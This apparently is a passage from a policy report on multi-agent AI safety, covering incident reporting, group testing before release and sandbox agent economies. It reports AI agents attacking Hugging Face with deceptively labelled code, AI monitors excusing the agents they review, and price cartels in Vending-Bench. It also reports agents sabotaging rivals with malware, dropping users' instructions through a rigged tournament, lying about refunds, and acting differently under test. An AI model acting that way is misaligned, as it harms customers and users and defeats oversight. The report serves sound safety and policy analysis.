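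METR's own investigation relied on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, which often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make the deception clear. A second copy of the model, asked to review the case, partly excused the agent because the other agents on the board had approved. METR found no sign that the model was lying but doubts that it would have noticed a lie. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz also found in 2026 that AI supervisors may misjudge other AI models.

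This does not prove that a model from another family would have done better. METR used only OpenAI's model, and the model's errors may have come from poor judgement rather than sympathy. An outside model might understand the agents' shorthand less well, and models from different companies may share weaknesses if they learned from similar text. A developer could test this with little effort by planting known violations in a sample of messages and checking which of them each monitor misses. Using a competitor's model would also mean giving it confidential research, unless the developer could run it on its own machines.

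Confidentiality is harder to protect outside the laboratory. The July agents were taking a test, but an assistant that books appointments or answers email will put its owner's private affairs into its messages. One reasonable arrangement is for an automated monitor to read everything, show people only the passages it flags, and log each time someone looks. METR's visit is a partial model, because AI systems did most of the reading and the investigators could publish only a few passages word for word, although the purpose was to protect trade secrets. Deleting messages early would also protect privacy, but it conflicts with the need to investigate. OpenAI made the copy of the July board on 20 July, 12 days after the board began, so deleting messages after a week would have erased the early planning.

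A rule must also specify who must be told about an incident, and how soon. Hugging Face discovered the attack itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had gone to law enforcement by 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. Once OpenAI had made the connection to its own agents, it acted quickly, informing Hugging Face on 20 July and the public the next day. By contrast, OpenAI knew about the wiki incident in June but acknowledged it publicly only after outside researchers had found the posts. Clark reports that OpenAI is now working on a framework for when and how to share information about such incidents.

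How early an incident is reported depends on what triggers the duty to report. If only damage to an outsider had to be reported, a developer might never have to report the wiki, and the July board would have qualified only once the attack was under way. If staff had to report any unauthorised channel they discovered between agents, OpenAI's leaders would have heard in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. The lower threshold seems right for reports inside a company, where a false alarm does little harm. For the public it might produce many trivial notices, so a regulator or an independent investigator could receive them first. Independent investigators currently need the developer's invitation. METR acknowledges that the fear of discouraging future invitations affected its judgement calls in drafting the report, although it stands by its conclusions. A legal duty to admit investigators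 after serious incidents would remove much of that pressure.

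## Testing agents in groups before release

Monitoring finds group failures only after the agents are deployed. Before releasing a model, a developer could look for these failures by running several agents together in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the outside world. The fullest public example of group testing is Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which describes about ten experiments, most of them with groups of Claude models. Anthropic published the results in August, when the models were already in use, but a developer could run the same experiments before release.

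### Price fixing with and without messages

In one experiment, Anthropic put three to eight agents into a Bertrand game, a market in which sellers of an identical product each set a price and buyers choose the cheapest. Competing sellers with equal costs undercut one another until the price is close to cost. Anthropic gave the agents the same wholesale price and had each maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors, below which none of them would sell.

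Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents, but they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings. A developer that searched only for incriminating messages would have passed this second group. Equal prices alone don't prove collusion, though, because sellers with the same costs also end up at the same price when they compete hard. Judging whether the agents colluded requires knowing how far the price was above cost, and Anthropic reports neither that margin nor the number of games it ran.

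Explicit collusion is easier to interpret, and it isn't unique to Claude. In *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, three buyers and three sellers traded over eight rounds and could send messages. Every model tested used the messages to form cartels.

### When copies make the same choice

Copies of one model tend to act alike, even with a vast number of options, if they have read similar things and run in similar software. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on building a computer game, 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to create something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects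 hit similar faults, although they could have warned one another.

Agents can do harm by making the same mistake together. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 1% chance of making a serious error. If they err independently, three or more will err in the same run about once in 300 runs. If they are perfect copies in identical situations, all 30 will err together once in 100 runs. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, so a developer that tests agents one at a time will not see the difference. Real populations lie between these extremes, and Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more because they will have different histories and makers.

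The job-queue experiment showed how this likeness can lead to miscoordination. Agents had to get jobs through a system of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Requesting slots more often helps one agent as long as the others don't do the same.

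Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practice, though it adds that success would depend on their instructions and on how readily the model collaborates. The pricing game shows the risk, because agents could use a forum meant for sharing a queue fairly to fix prices. Talking also doesn't always help agents cooperate. Anthropic's agents could talk in a repeated prisoner's dilemma too, where each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody does. They all settled on the same strategy, betrayed one another at the same moment and lowered everyone's reward. Similar agents formed a cartel in one game and hurt each other in another, and it would have been hard to predict which would happen in each game without running both.

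Group size also matters. When Anthropic had between 10 and 80 agents write a fantasy game together for 12 hours, the share of contributions that made it into the shared code fell as the groups grew. It fell steeply for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most clashes, mainly by rarely editing one another's files. A developer that tested only groups of ten would have missed much of the older models' trouble.

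### Facts that only one agent knows

A group of well-intentioned agents can also make a bad decision. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four agents knew favoured the worse option, but other facts, each known to only one agent, decisively favoured the better one. The agents talked and then voted. Across 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

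Most of the groups were right less than half the time, which is worse than chance, because the shared evidence favored the wrong answer and discussion seldom corrected it. Human groups are known for the same fault. Their members keep quiet about what only they know, or stop pressing it once the others seem to agree.

Trusting a lone dissenter more would help in these votes, but it could hurt elsewhere. In a companion experiment, an agent made a series of decisions based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate, without being told that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. A developer could improve that score by making a model more suspicious of everyone, but the model might then vote worse. If a release depended on only one of these tests,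 the developer could pass it by fixing one fault and causing the other.

### Three agents with conflicting orders

Anthropic based one experiment on something it had seen in real use. It told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The program ran on a machine that all three could access, and at first no copy knew the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs for each model.

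In every model's runs, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and turned to sabotage, including malware that copied itself. Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed on a way to stop. Runs in the fourth group never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or never settled.

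The 98% figure reflects only how the runs ended, so it leaves out forceful actions that agents took earlier and later undid. In some runs, a Mythos 5 agent won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic observes that its Mythos models often lock out rivals before settling, and that more capable models can take forceful action faster. On a real system, such actions might cause damage before the agent reverses them.

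Agents may also agree to a truce without consulting the users who gave them their tasks. In many of the successful runs, the agents removed their malicious software, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in, which is about the best outcome one could hope for. But in several runs, the Mythos 5 agents instead held a tournament to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for a criterion that would seem neutral but still favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up their tasks. Although nobody was locked out, two of the three users would have found that their agents had agreed to abandon their instructions. A stricter score would count a run as a success only if the agents committed no sabotage before the truce and a person with authority had approved it.

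### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Anthropic's experiments set Claude agents against each other, while Vending-Bench Arena, by the San Francisco company Andon Labs, can mix models from different makers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the Arena grew out of a test in which a single agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. *Andon Labs*, an online summary of the company's work for Anthropic, quotes an Arena prompt that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown.

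Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel there. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview behaved similarly and also lied about refunds. Anthropic blamed training in business skills and resistance to hostile agents, and left it out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 no longer lied or tried to gain power over rivals but still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. Anderson's account that the misconduct disappeared after the change is therefore only partly right. In one case, Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, agreed to the deal anyway and raised its main drink prices by about 34%.

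The change in training seems to have made Opus 4.8 worse at dealing with wholesalers. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent ones as Opus 4.7 did and negotiated worse terms with honest ones. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the model's system card, also notes some backsliding in adversarial situations and gives the missing training as the likely cause. Andon Labs suspects that memory limits explain part of the poor business results. Still, a developer that trains only to pass a collusion test may release an agent that others can cheat more easily.

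The improvement did not last. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed price fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later considered presenting it as "market stabilization". In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This difference could be due to chance, since a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to collude.

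By July the Arena included Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which is made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Reece (2026) reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50, then charged $2.14 after the others agreed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 had recognised that price fixing might violate American antitrust law, but later moved towards it anyway.

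The number of broken truces is hard to interpret, because breaking a truce shows that an agent does not keep its word but also helps customers when it ends a cartel. In this case, customers still paid 43% above cost after Sol broke the truce, so price is a better measure of the harm than the number of promises kept or broken.

### What system cards report

A system card describes the tests a developer ran on a model it is releasing. Anderson wrote in late August 2026 that Vending-Bench Arena was the only group test in such cards, apart from some basic capability tests for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, has a section on Vending-Bench.

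The two capability tests appear in Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. In one, agents search the web for hard-to-find facts, and a team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 percentage points above the best single agent. In the other, ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program from its finished version and its documentation, and a team of five reached a given score 2.2 times as fast as one agent. Anthropic's 1 September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists only ProgramBench under its heading for multi-agent tests. These tests measure how well, how fast and how cheaply a team does a job. All the agents share one task, usually under a lead agent, so they have little occasion to collude against anyone or to fight.

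A team's capability matters for safety when the skill itself is dangerous. In one of the August experiments, Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. With Mythos Preview, they found 266, while separate agents with assigned places to look found 21 on about a quarter of the computing budget. About half of the group's finds were outside the assigned places, and inside them the two methods did about equally well relative to their computing budgets. But the two methods found only 12 of the same flaws. A developer that measures hacking skill only with isolated agents would therefore miss much of what a coordinated group can find.

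### How little a clean result proves

Suppose a developer repeats the experiment with conflicting orders 120 times and sees no failures. If such groups fail in a fraction p of runs, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest plausible failure rate, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 120 runs this rate is 2.5%, so up to about 250 of 10,000 such groups in real use could still fail.

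| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Total time at four hours a run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% | 120 | 20 days |
| 1% | 300 | 50 days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 500 days |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | nearly 14 years |

A developer can run many groups in parallel, so the last column measures cost rather than delay. The runs also have to be independent. Three agents in each of 120 runs make 360 agents but only 120 tests, since the agents in a run react to one another. Small samples leave much more uncertainty. GPT-5.5 joined no cartel in five Arena runs, but by the exact formula this result is consistent with a true rate as high as 45%.

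Failing a group test is more informative than passing one. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues point out in *Agents of Chaos* that a single concrete counterexample demonstrates a weakness, whereas showing robustness takes extensive evidence. If agents form a cartel in even one run, we know they can do so under those conditions. Group tests are therefore much better at finding faults than at certifying that there are none.

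### Mixed groups, long runs and agents that recognise a test

The 2.5% also applies only to the mix of agents in the test. Opus 4.8 started no cartel in the five Arena runs with Fable 5 but joined when Fable 5 invited it. If its only rival had been GPT-5.5, it might have shown no sign of colluding. Testing every mix is expensive. Ten models can form 220 different groups of three, counting groups with several copies of one model, and testing each group 120 times would take 26,400 runs. The set of possible groups also changes whenever any company releases a model, and a developer can't normally test against a competitor's unreleased models.

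What agents know about each other may also matter. TechFeed reports that agents in the July Arena knew their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms concealed which model ran which business. An agent that recognised a copy of itself might trust it more, or predict its next move better. A developer could check this by running the same group with the models' names shown and with them hidden.

Some failures take longer to appear than a test lasts. The 120 runs with conflicting orders add up to 20 days of activity for each model, but no run lasted more than four hours, so they cannot reveal a problem that first appears on the fifth day. Vending-Bench covers only a simulated year. Shapira and colleagues came closer to ordinary use in February 2026, when they ran agents with lasting memory, email and a shared chat server for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to break them. The failures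 included unsafe practices that passed from one agent to another. The study was not meant to estimate how often this happens, and people prompted most of what the agents did, so it reveals little about a population that runs for months on its own.

Agents that recognise a test can behave better or worse than they would outside it. Opus 4.8 often noted that it was in a simulation. If it believes that no customer is real, it may collude more readily than it would in a real shop. But it also wondered what punishment the simulation might contain, and Andon Labs found that when it refused to collude, it usually seemed to fear the consequences rather than object on ethical grounds. An agent that behaves well for that reason may stop once it expects no punishment. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* similarly warns that training on a test's scenarios can suppress bad behaviour in those scenarios but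 not elsewhere.

According to AI Engineer (2026), Lukas Petersson, who heads Andon Labs, responded by moving his agents into real businesses, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Misconduct there can no longer be excused on the grounds that nobody can get hurt, but real people are now at risk. An open network such as Moltbook carries the same risk, with even less control over who takes part. Before release, a more practical step is to vary how realistic the scenario looks and see whether behaviour changes. If collusion rises or falls sharply when the setting looks real, the developer knows not to rely on the laboratory figure.

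### What a release rule would have to specify

A rule that made release depend on group tests would first need to define failure by how the agents affect people outside the group. In a market test, failure could mean prices that exceed cost by more than a stated margin, whether or not the agents exchanged messages. In a test where agents have conflicting orders, it could mean any sabotage, or any settlement that drops a user's instructions without asking a person. A rule that only banned "collusion" would leave developers to decide whether identical prices count.

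It would also have to fix the number of runs in advance, since a developer could otherwise stop after a lucky streak. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes 300 runs without a failure, or about 470 if the rule tolerates one. An authority might reasonably demand the higher figures only for agents that will handle money or run important systems, and accept a few hundred runs for the rest.

Choosing which agents to put in the groups is harder. At a minimum, developers should test a new model with copies of itself, its predecessor, leading models from other makers and at least one agent instructed to cheat. If a mixed group fails, it may be unclear which model is at fault. Fable 5 proposed the cartels, for example, but Opus 4.8 accepted. One solution is to run each group with the new model and again with the version it replaces, then compare the failure rates. To detect a rise from 10% to 20%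 with reasonable reliability, a developer needs about 200 runs with each version.

The rule must specify which tools, channels and safeguards the agents have, because agents that collude in a market without safeguards may behave differently in one with public fines. It must also specify how long the runs last. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* also calls for test environments that other researchers can reproduce and a principled account of when results carry over to real use. These aims partly conflict with the need to keep scenarios secret so that developers cannot train on them. An outside tester could publish the general design and keep the particular scenarios private. The tester should not rely on a model from the same family as the agents to judge the results. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this objection to Anthropic's alignment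 assessment.

Containment needs its own standard, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A group of agents with hacking skills and an incentive to cheat is dangerous even before release. The standard should require live monitoring and a person who can stop the test.

Developers need a response to a failed test that stops short of banning the model. A model that forms cartels may be safe as a coding assistant for one person, so the developer could release it for that use but block it from setting prices or negotiating with other agents until it passes. This works only while the developer controls how customers use the model, and it loses that control once it publishes the model's weights for anyone to run. Developers should also repeat the test after any major retraining, because the record from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 shows that an improvement in one version can vanish in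 the next.

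## Sandbox economies with controlled borders

No developer can test every mix of agents that will later meet. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind therefore propose limiting the damage a bad mix can do by giving agents their own market. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Unlike a sandbox used for pre-release testing, this one would be permanent and would do useful work.

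People may build a sandbox economy deliberately, or one may emerge as many people adopt agents. These economies also differ in permeability, which is how much events inside and outside affect each other. Nothing crosses an impermeable border, so a crash inside harms nobody outside. Money, goods and information can cross a semi-permeable border, but only at defined points that someone monitors and can close. A fully permeable economy that nobody planned amounts to agents taking part in the existing economy, which Tomašev and colleagues expect to happen by default.

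Their main reason for wanting a border is the speed at which agents trade. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs apparently set off a sudden market collapse, and agents that negotiate thousands of deals a minute could do the same in other markets. One way to protect the wider economy is to give agents a separate currency and have people oversee its exchange into ordinary money. If the currency collapsed, an overseer could close the exchange. This would contain financial losses better than practical ones, because a firm that relied on agents inside the market to plan its deliveries would still be unable to make them.

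Tomašev and colleagues reject a complete seal because agents that can't affect anything outside are useless. Their proposal is therefore really about semi-permeable borders.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025), by four of these researchers and a new co-author, gives a further reason for such a border. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. Under the patchwork AGI hypothesis, AGI may first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which is generally capable. Most safety research assumes instead that one developer will build AGI as a single system.

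The paper illustrates this with a financial report. One agent takes the order and delegates the search for company filings to a second. A third extracts the figures, a fourth runs the trend analysis, and the first writes the summary. None of them could have produced the report alone. Businesses have a reason to build such networks because a specialist that costs less than the best general model is often good enough. Shared communication protocols also make it easier for agents to find and hire one another. With enough specialists, the network might be able to do everything people can.

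That could happen without anyone noticing, because there would be no single system to test. The paper suggests watching for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. The change could be gradual, or sudden if a better program for dividing up tasks were introduced.

The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. *Position* (2026) uses theoretical derivations to argue that systems of specialised agents are a foreseeable route to AGI. This supports the value of dividing labour, but doesn't show that a network will reach AGI before a single model does. Single models have also improved quickly. According to the December paper, most models could complete only software tasks that take a person under three hours, whereas in May 2026 METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos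 Preview. In Anthropic's web-search test, the team did only slightly better than the best single agent, although its members were not specialists.

If the hypothesis is false and one company builds a generally capable system first, the tests and controls inside that company matter most, because the system could do harm before it entered any market. Tomašev and colleagues reply that their framework would still be needed to manage dealings between several such systems. Fraud, crashes and cartels can also happen without AGI, so much of the case for a controlled market would still hold. Searching for emerging clusters of intelligence would lose most of its value. The market's safeguards might also fail against one participant far more capable than the agents and people checking it.

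### One transaction from request to payment

Suppose a retailer's agent wants to hire another agent to extract sales figures from 400 company reports. The two papers together suggest the following sequence:

1. **Identity.** Each agent has a cryptographic key that others can't forge. A central directory links it to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner. If an agent creates another agent, the link to the owner carries over.
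2. **Credentials.** The seller's agent presents signed digital certificates, for example from a marketplace where it completed similar jobs. The buyer's agent can check that the signature is genuine, but must decide for itself whether to trust the issuer.
3. **Reputation.** The buyer's agent looks at the seller's whole collection of certificates. Agents that have breached trust should no longer be in the market, because the operator revokes their credentials.
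4. **Contract and spending limit.** A smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, holds the payment and records which data the seller may use. A high bid may need the owner's approval. The buyer's agent can prove that it has enough money without revealing its total budget.
5. **Work.** The seller's agent gets the reports through an approved gateway instead of the open web. Its registered role determines what it may read.
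6. **Payment.** An AI judge compares the result with the contract. If the work passes, the contract releases the money.
7. **Audit record.** Every step goes into a ledger that links each entry mathematically to the one before, so that later tampering shows.

If the retailer's agent then wants to use the figures to order real goods, a person must first approve the order.

Now suppose the seller's agent malfunctions and starts hiring hundreds of other agents. A circuit breaker, which responds automatically to warning signs such as a jump in the number of transactions, first slows that agent or raises its fees. If the problem spreads, it can pause all non-essential activity in the market. An automated system holds suspect transactions and collects evidence, and people decide the difficult cases. Trading resumes once they have understood and contained the problem.

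The AI judge is a weak point in this design. A market that pays agents according to a judge's verdict gives them a reason to study and fool the judge, much as OpenAI's agents tried to do with their scorer. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that judges would need protection from manipulation and should come from independent bodies.

### Four layers of defence

Market rules are only one of the layers in the December paper:

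| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market design | Limit harm through the rules of trade | Gated borders, identity, deposits, circuit breakers, taxes on harm to others |
| Baseline agent safety | Admit only agents that meet minimum standards | Resistance to manipulation, reliable shutdown, a separate sandbox for each agent |
| Monitoring and oversight | Catch what the rules did not foresee | Live tracking of risks, trained human overseers, staged attacks, tools for investigating failures |
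| Regulation | Supply authority from outside the market | Legal liability, standards, insurance, limits on monopoly, international agreements |

The paper argues that the layers together would be robust if their failures were largely uncorrelated, but several of them depend on the same directory. If a fraudster registers under a false name, their agents can acquire a false reputation, the insurer misjudges the risk, and a court has nobody to hold liable. The market can still seize a deposit, because it doesn't need to know who paid it.

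### Why reputation needs costly identities

Suppose an agent can gain 50 by taking payment and delivering nothing. Its good reputation is worth 200 in future business, and cheating destroys it. An agent that can never change its identity loses 150 by cheating. But if its owner can register a new identity for 5, and customers trust the new identity as much as the old, cheating pays:

| Situation | Gain from cheating | Reputation lost for good | New identity | Deposit lost | Net result |
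| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent identity | 50 | 200 | – | – | −150 |
| Replaceable identity | 50 | 0 | 5 | – | +45 |
| Replaceable identity, deposit of 60 | 50 | 0 | 5 | 60 | −15 |

The middle row assumes that the owner recovers the whole value of the old reputation at once. If customers are wary of newcomers, rebuilding takes time and some of the 200 is lost permanently. Cheating becomes unprofitable once that loss exceeds 45. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) develops a fuller model of this kind, in which the cost of cheating includes both lost future business and the expense of starting again. It also shows that a good reputation can tempt an agent to cheat as well as deter it, because customers entrust more money to an agent with a good name.

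A deposit deters cheating only if someone detects it. In the example, an undetected cheat keeps 50 and a detected one has a net loss of 15, so cheating is still profitable on average unless the chance of detection is above about 77%. An agent that cheats two customers at once gains 100 and loses the same 60, so the deposit has to grow with the amount of business at stake. Honest agents must also tie up money, which Gatta and colleagues warn may affect how much effort those agents put into their work.

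When identities are easy to create, one party can also pose as many, which is called a Sybil attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that registers many others to vouch for it, so that it looks to a customer like a popular and well-reviewed supplier. The paper suggests tying each agent to a human principal and letting other agents see which ones belong to the same person.

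The public registry ERC-8004 shows what happens without this link. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and lets anyone register an agent and rate others. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May. Only 3–15% had a valid file and a working service. The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but this didn't stop coordinated reviews. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59–91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as apparent Sybils. On one blockchain, removing their ratings left 87% of rated agents with no valid rating. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was under six cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on the other two, far below the 5 in the example.

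Other designs make fake reviews less useful without checking anyone's legal identity. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a seller by following chains of past payments outwards from suppliers the buyer already trusts. Fake customers therefore count for little unless real ones have paid them. The team tested this on 66 million agent transactions worth $6.1 million, using simulated attackers. Manipulating the ratings of 813 buyers cost the attackers 20% of what those buyers spent, and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that compares buyers' habits. However, the design also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because they have no such chain. *AgentValve* (2026) objects to any system that turns one global score directly into a decision to pay, because the score doesn't limit how much money a buyer puts at risk.

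The two DeepMind papers differ somewhat on identity. The September paper suggests that disposable agents created for temporary tasks could use identifiers that need no registration, but these are the identities a cheat would want. The December paper requires agents to have a verified legal owner before they can enter. The worked example supports the December rule, or at least a deposit for any agent without an owner on record.

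### Pressure to open the border

The December paper describes a "leakage problem". The market is valuable because it affects the outside world, but harm can escape through every channel to the outside. Each firm therefore has a reason to ask for one more channel. Suppose that opening a new channel earns a firm 10 and adds an expected loss of 30, which falls equally on 100 firms. The firm's own share of that loss is only 0.3, so it goes ahead. If all 100 firms do the same, each earns 10 and has an expected loss of 30.

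Tomašev and colleagues recognise that no single firm can solve this collective-action problem. They suggest the law might ban transactions with unregistered agents, and high-risk sectors might first require tests behind a sealed border. They would begin with narrow, controllable uses. Such a law could work inside one country, but agents can trade across national borders, so the later paper calls for common international standards.

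Developments since then fit their prediction that an open market is the default. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reported that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX was launching a market where agents hire and pay one another by themselves. *The Agent Economy* (2026) goes further and proposes giving agents identities independent of any human operator. Markets can also appear without anyone planning them. In experiments in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents that needed scarce energy to keep running began to exchange resources and negotiate without any economic instructions.

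Human approval at the border is also hard to sustain. The *Anduin* data contain about 420,000 payments a day, averaging nine cents each. If each check took ten seconds, nearly 150 people would have to work full time to approve $39,000 of payments a day. The December paper concedes that a capable system might also overwhelm or manipulate human reviewers. A fixed budget makes more sense for small payments, with people checking only large or unusual ones.

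### Power, inequality and harms without a price

Whoever runs the market can expel agents, freeze their money and see every deal. The December paper warns that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, might capture these controls and disable them or turn them against others. It recommends several independent overseers and a balance between central and decentralised control, but doesn't say how to keep the overseers honest. It also recommends hiding the monitoring thresholds from participants so that agents can't stay just below them. This makes it harder to hold the operator to account. If the operator suspended a firm's agent, the firm would struggle to tell whether the operator had applied the rules fairly, though an outside auditor with full access could check.

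Removing the central operator doesn't necessarily spread power. Xiong and colleagues found that 1% of the wallets that hold agents on Ethereum's open registry own 58.5% of those agents. The December paper proposes taxing large participants for excessive computing power and placing extra checks on anyone who accumulates too much.

To address unequal ability among agents, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each user the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources, an idea that follows the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The result would count as fair if nobody preferred another user's purchases and leftover money to their own. Users might have to prove that they are unique humans to claim an allowance, because otherwise one person could collect thousands of allowances. The researchers concede that a more capable agent could still bid more cleverly.

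Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that this concession matters. In the experiment, 69 employees each received $100, and Claude agents bought and sold their belongings for a week in December 2025 without consulting them. In two of the four versions of the market, Anthropic randomly gave some people Opus 4.5, then its best model, and others the smaller Haiku 4.5. Despite the equal budgets, people with Opus had more bargaining power. For the same item, they got $2.68 more on average when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12.

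The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as people with the stronger agent did, and of 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Asking users whether they envy anyone may therefore miss the disadvantage. The operator could instead compare prices across models, or offer every user the same model.

Markets have the most trouble handling harms that nobody prices. The December paper proposes taxing these harms, such as when an agent fills a shared database with repetitive text and makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. The market could charge a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant and a low one for new information. The paper acknowledges that redundancy is sometimes useful and that each kind of problem would need its own measure of value. The fee works because similarity is easy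 to calculate and the victims use the same database, but market prices don't reflect the harm to someone outside the market who loses a job to agents. For that harm, the September paper proposes retraining and a stronger social safety net, and it accepts that markets can't capture every human need.

### Trials up to late 2026

Of the recent trials, *Project Deal* is the closest to a small sandbox economy. Anthropic built it deliberately, limited the budgets and let people exchange the goods only in person. In the version that counted, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. But the participants were volunteers from one company, all the agents were Claude models, and Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

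Payment companies are testing the parts of the design that concern identity and spending. Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, introduced in June 2026, lets a business give its agents credentials, define what they may buy and enforce a spending limit when they pay. The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a marketing agency's agent made nine payments to two suppliers for campaign research and images, within an approved budget. The system was still a pilot in October. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports another completed trial, in Singapore, where each transaction left an auditable record and merchants could see which business an agent represented.

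Visa's pilot has a tighter border. According to The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments*, a registered agent pays suppliers through their websites, but each payment must match an invoice the buyer has already approved. An agent that went wrong would have little opportunity to spend money on anything else.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs something like the supervised pilots that Tomašev and colleagues recommend. Its AI Live Testing programme lets firms try out AI with real customers under the regulator's supervision. GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes how the payment company used the programme to test an agent that sets up donations to the food-bank charity Trussell. The first live payment took place in September 2026, and the donor still confirms the payment. GoCardless says the trial validated its view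 that bank-to-bank payments suit agents best, but the company sells such payments, and donations to one charity are weak evidence.

These payment trials check each purchase separately, which would stop an agent from overspending but would not stop a hundred agents from fixing a price while each stayed within its budget. Testing the rest of the design would require many competing agents, some told to cheat, in a market with its own currency and a working circuit breaker. Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with a contained public task, such as managing a university campus's energy grid.

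## Public rules and fines in a simulated market

In January 2026, researchers mainly at Sapienza University of Rome and DEXAI's Icaro Lab tested whether public rules with automatic fines would stop competing agents from dividing a market between them. They published two papers with the main title *Institutional AI*. One sets out the theory, and the other reports the experiment, in which language models ran competing firms.

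### What collusion earns and what a fine must cost

In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price depends on their total output. Suppose two firms make an identical product at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price is 100 minus the total quantity. If they produce q₁ and q₂ units, the first firm's profit is (90 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁, which is highest when q₁ = (90 − q₂)/2. When both firms choose their quantities this way, each produces 30 units, and neither can increase its profit by changing only its own quantity.

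If they collude, they maximise their joint profit by making 45 between them. But a firm that expects its rival to make 22.5 does best to make 33.75:

| | Quantities | Price | Profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both compete | 30 and 30 | 40 | 900 and 900 |
| Both collude | 22.5 and 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 and 1,012.5 |
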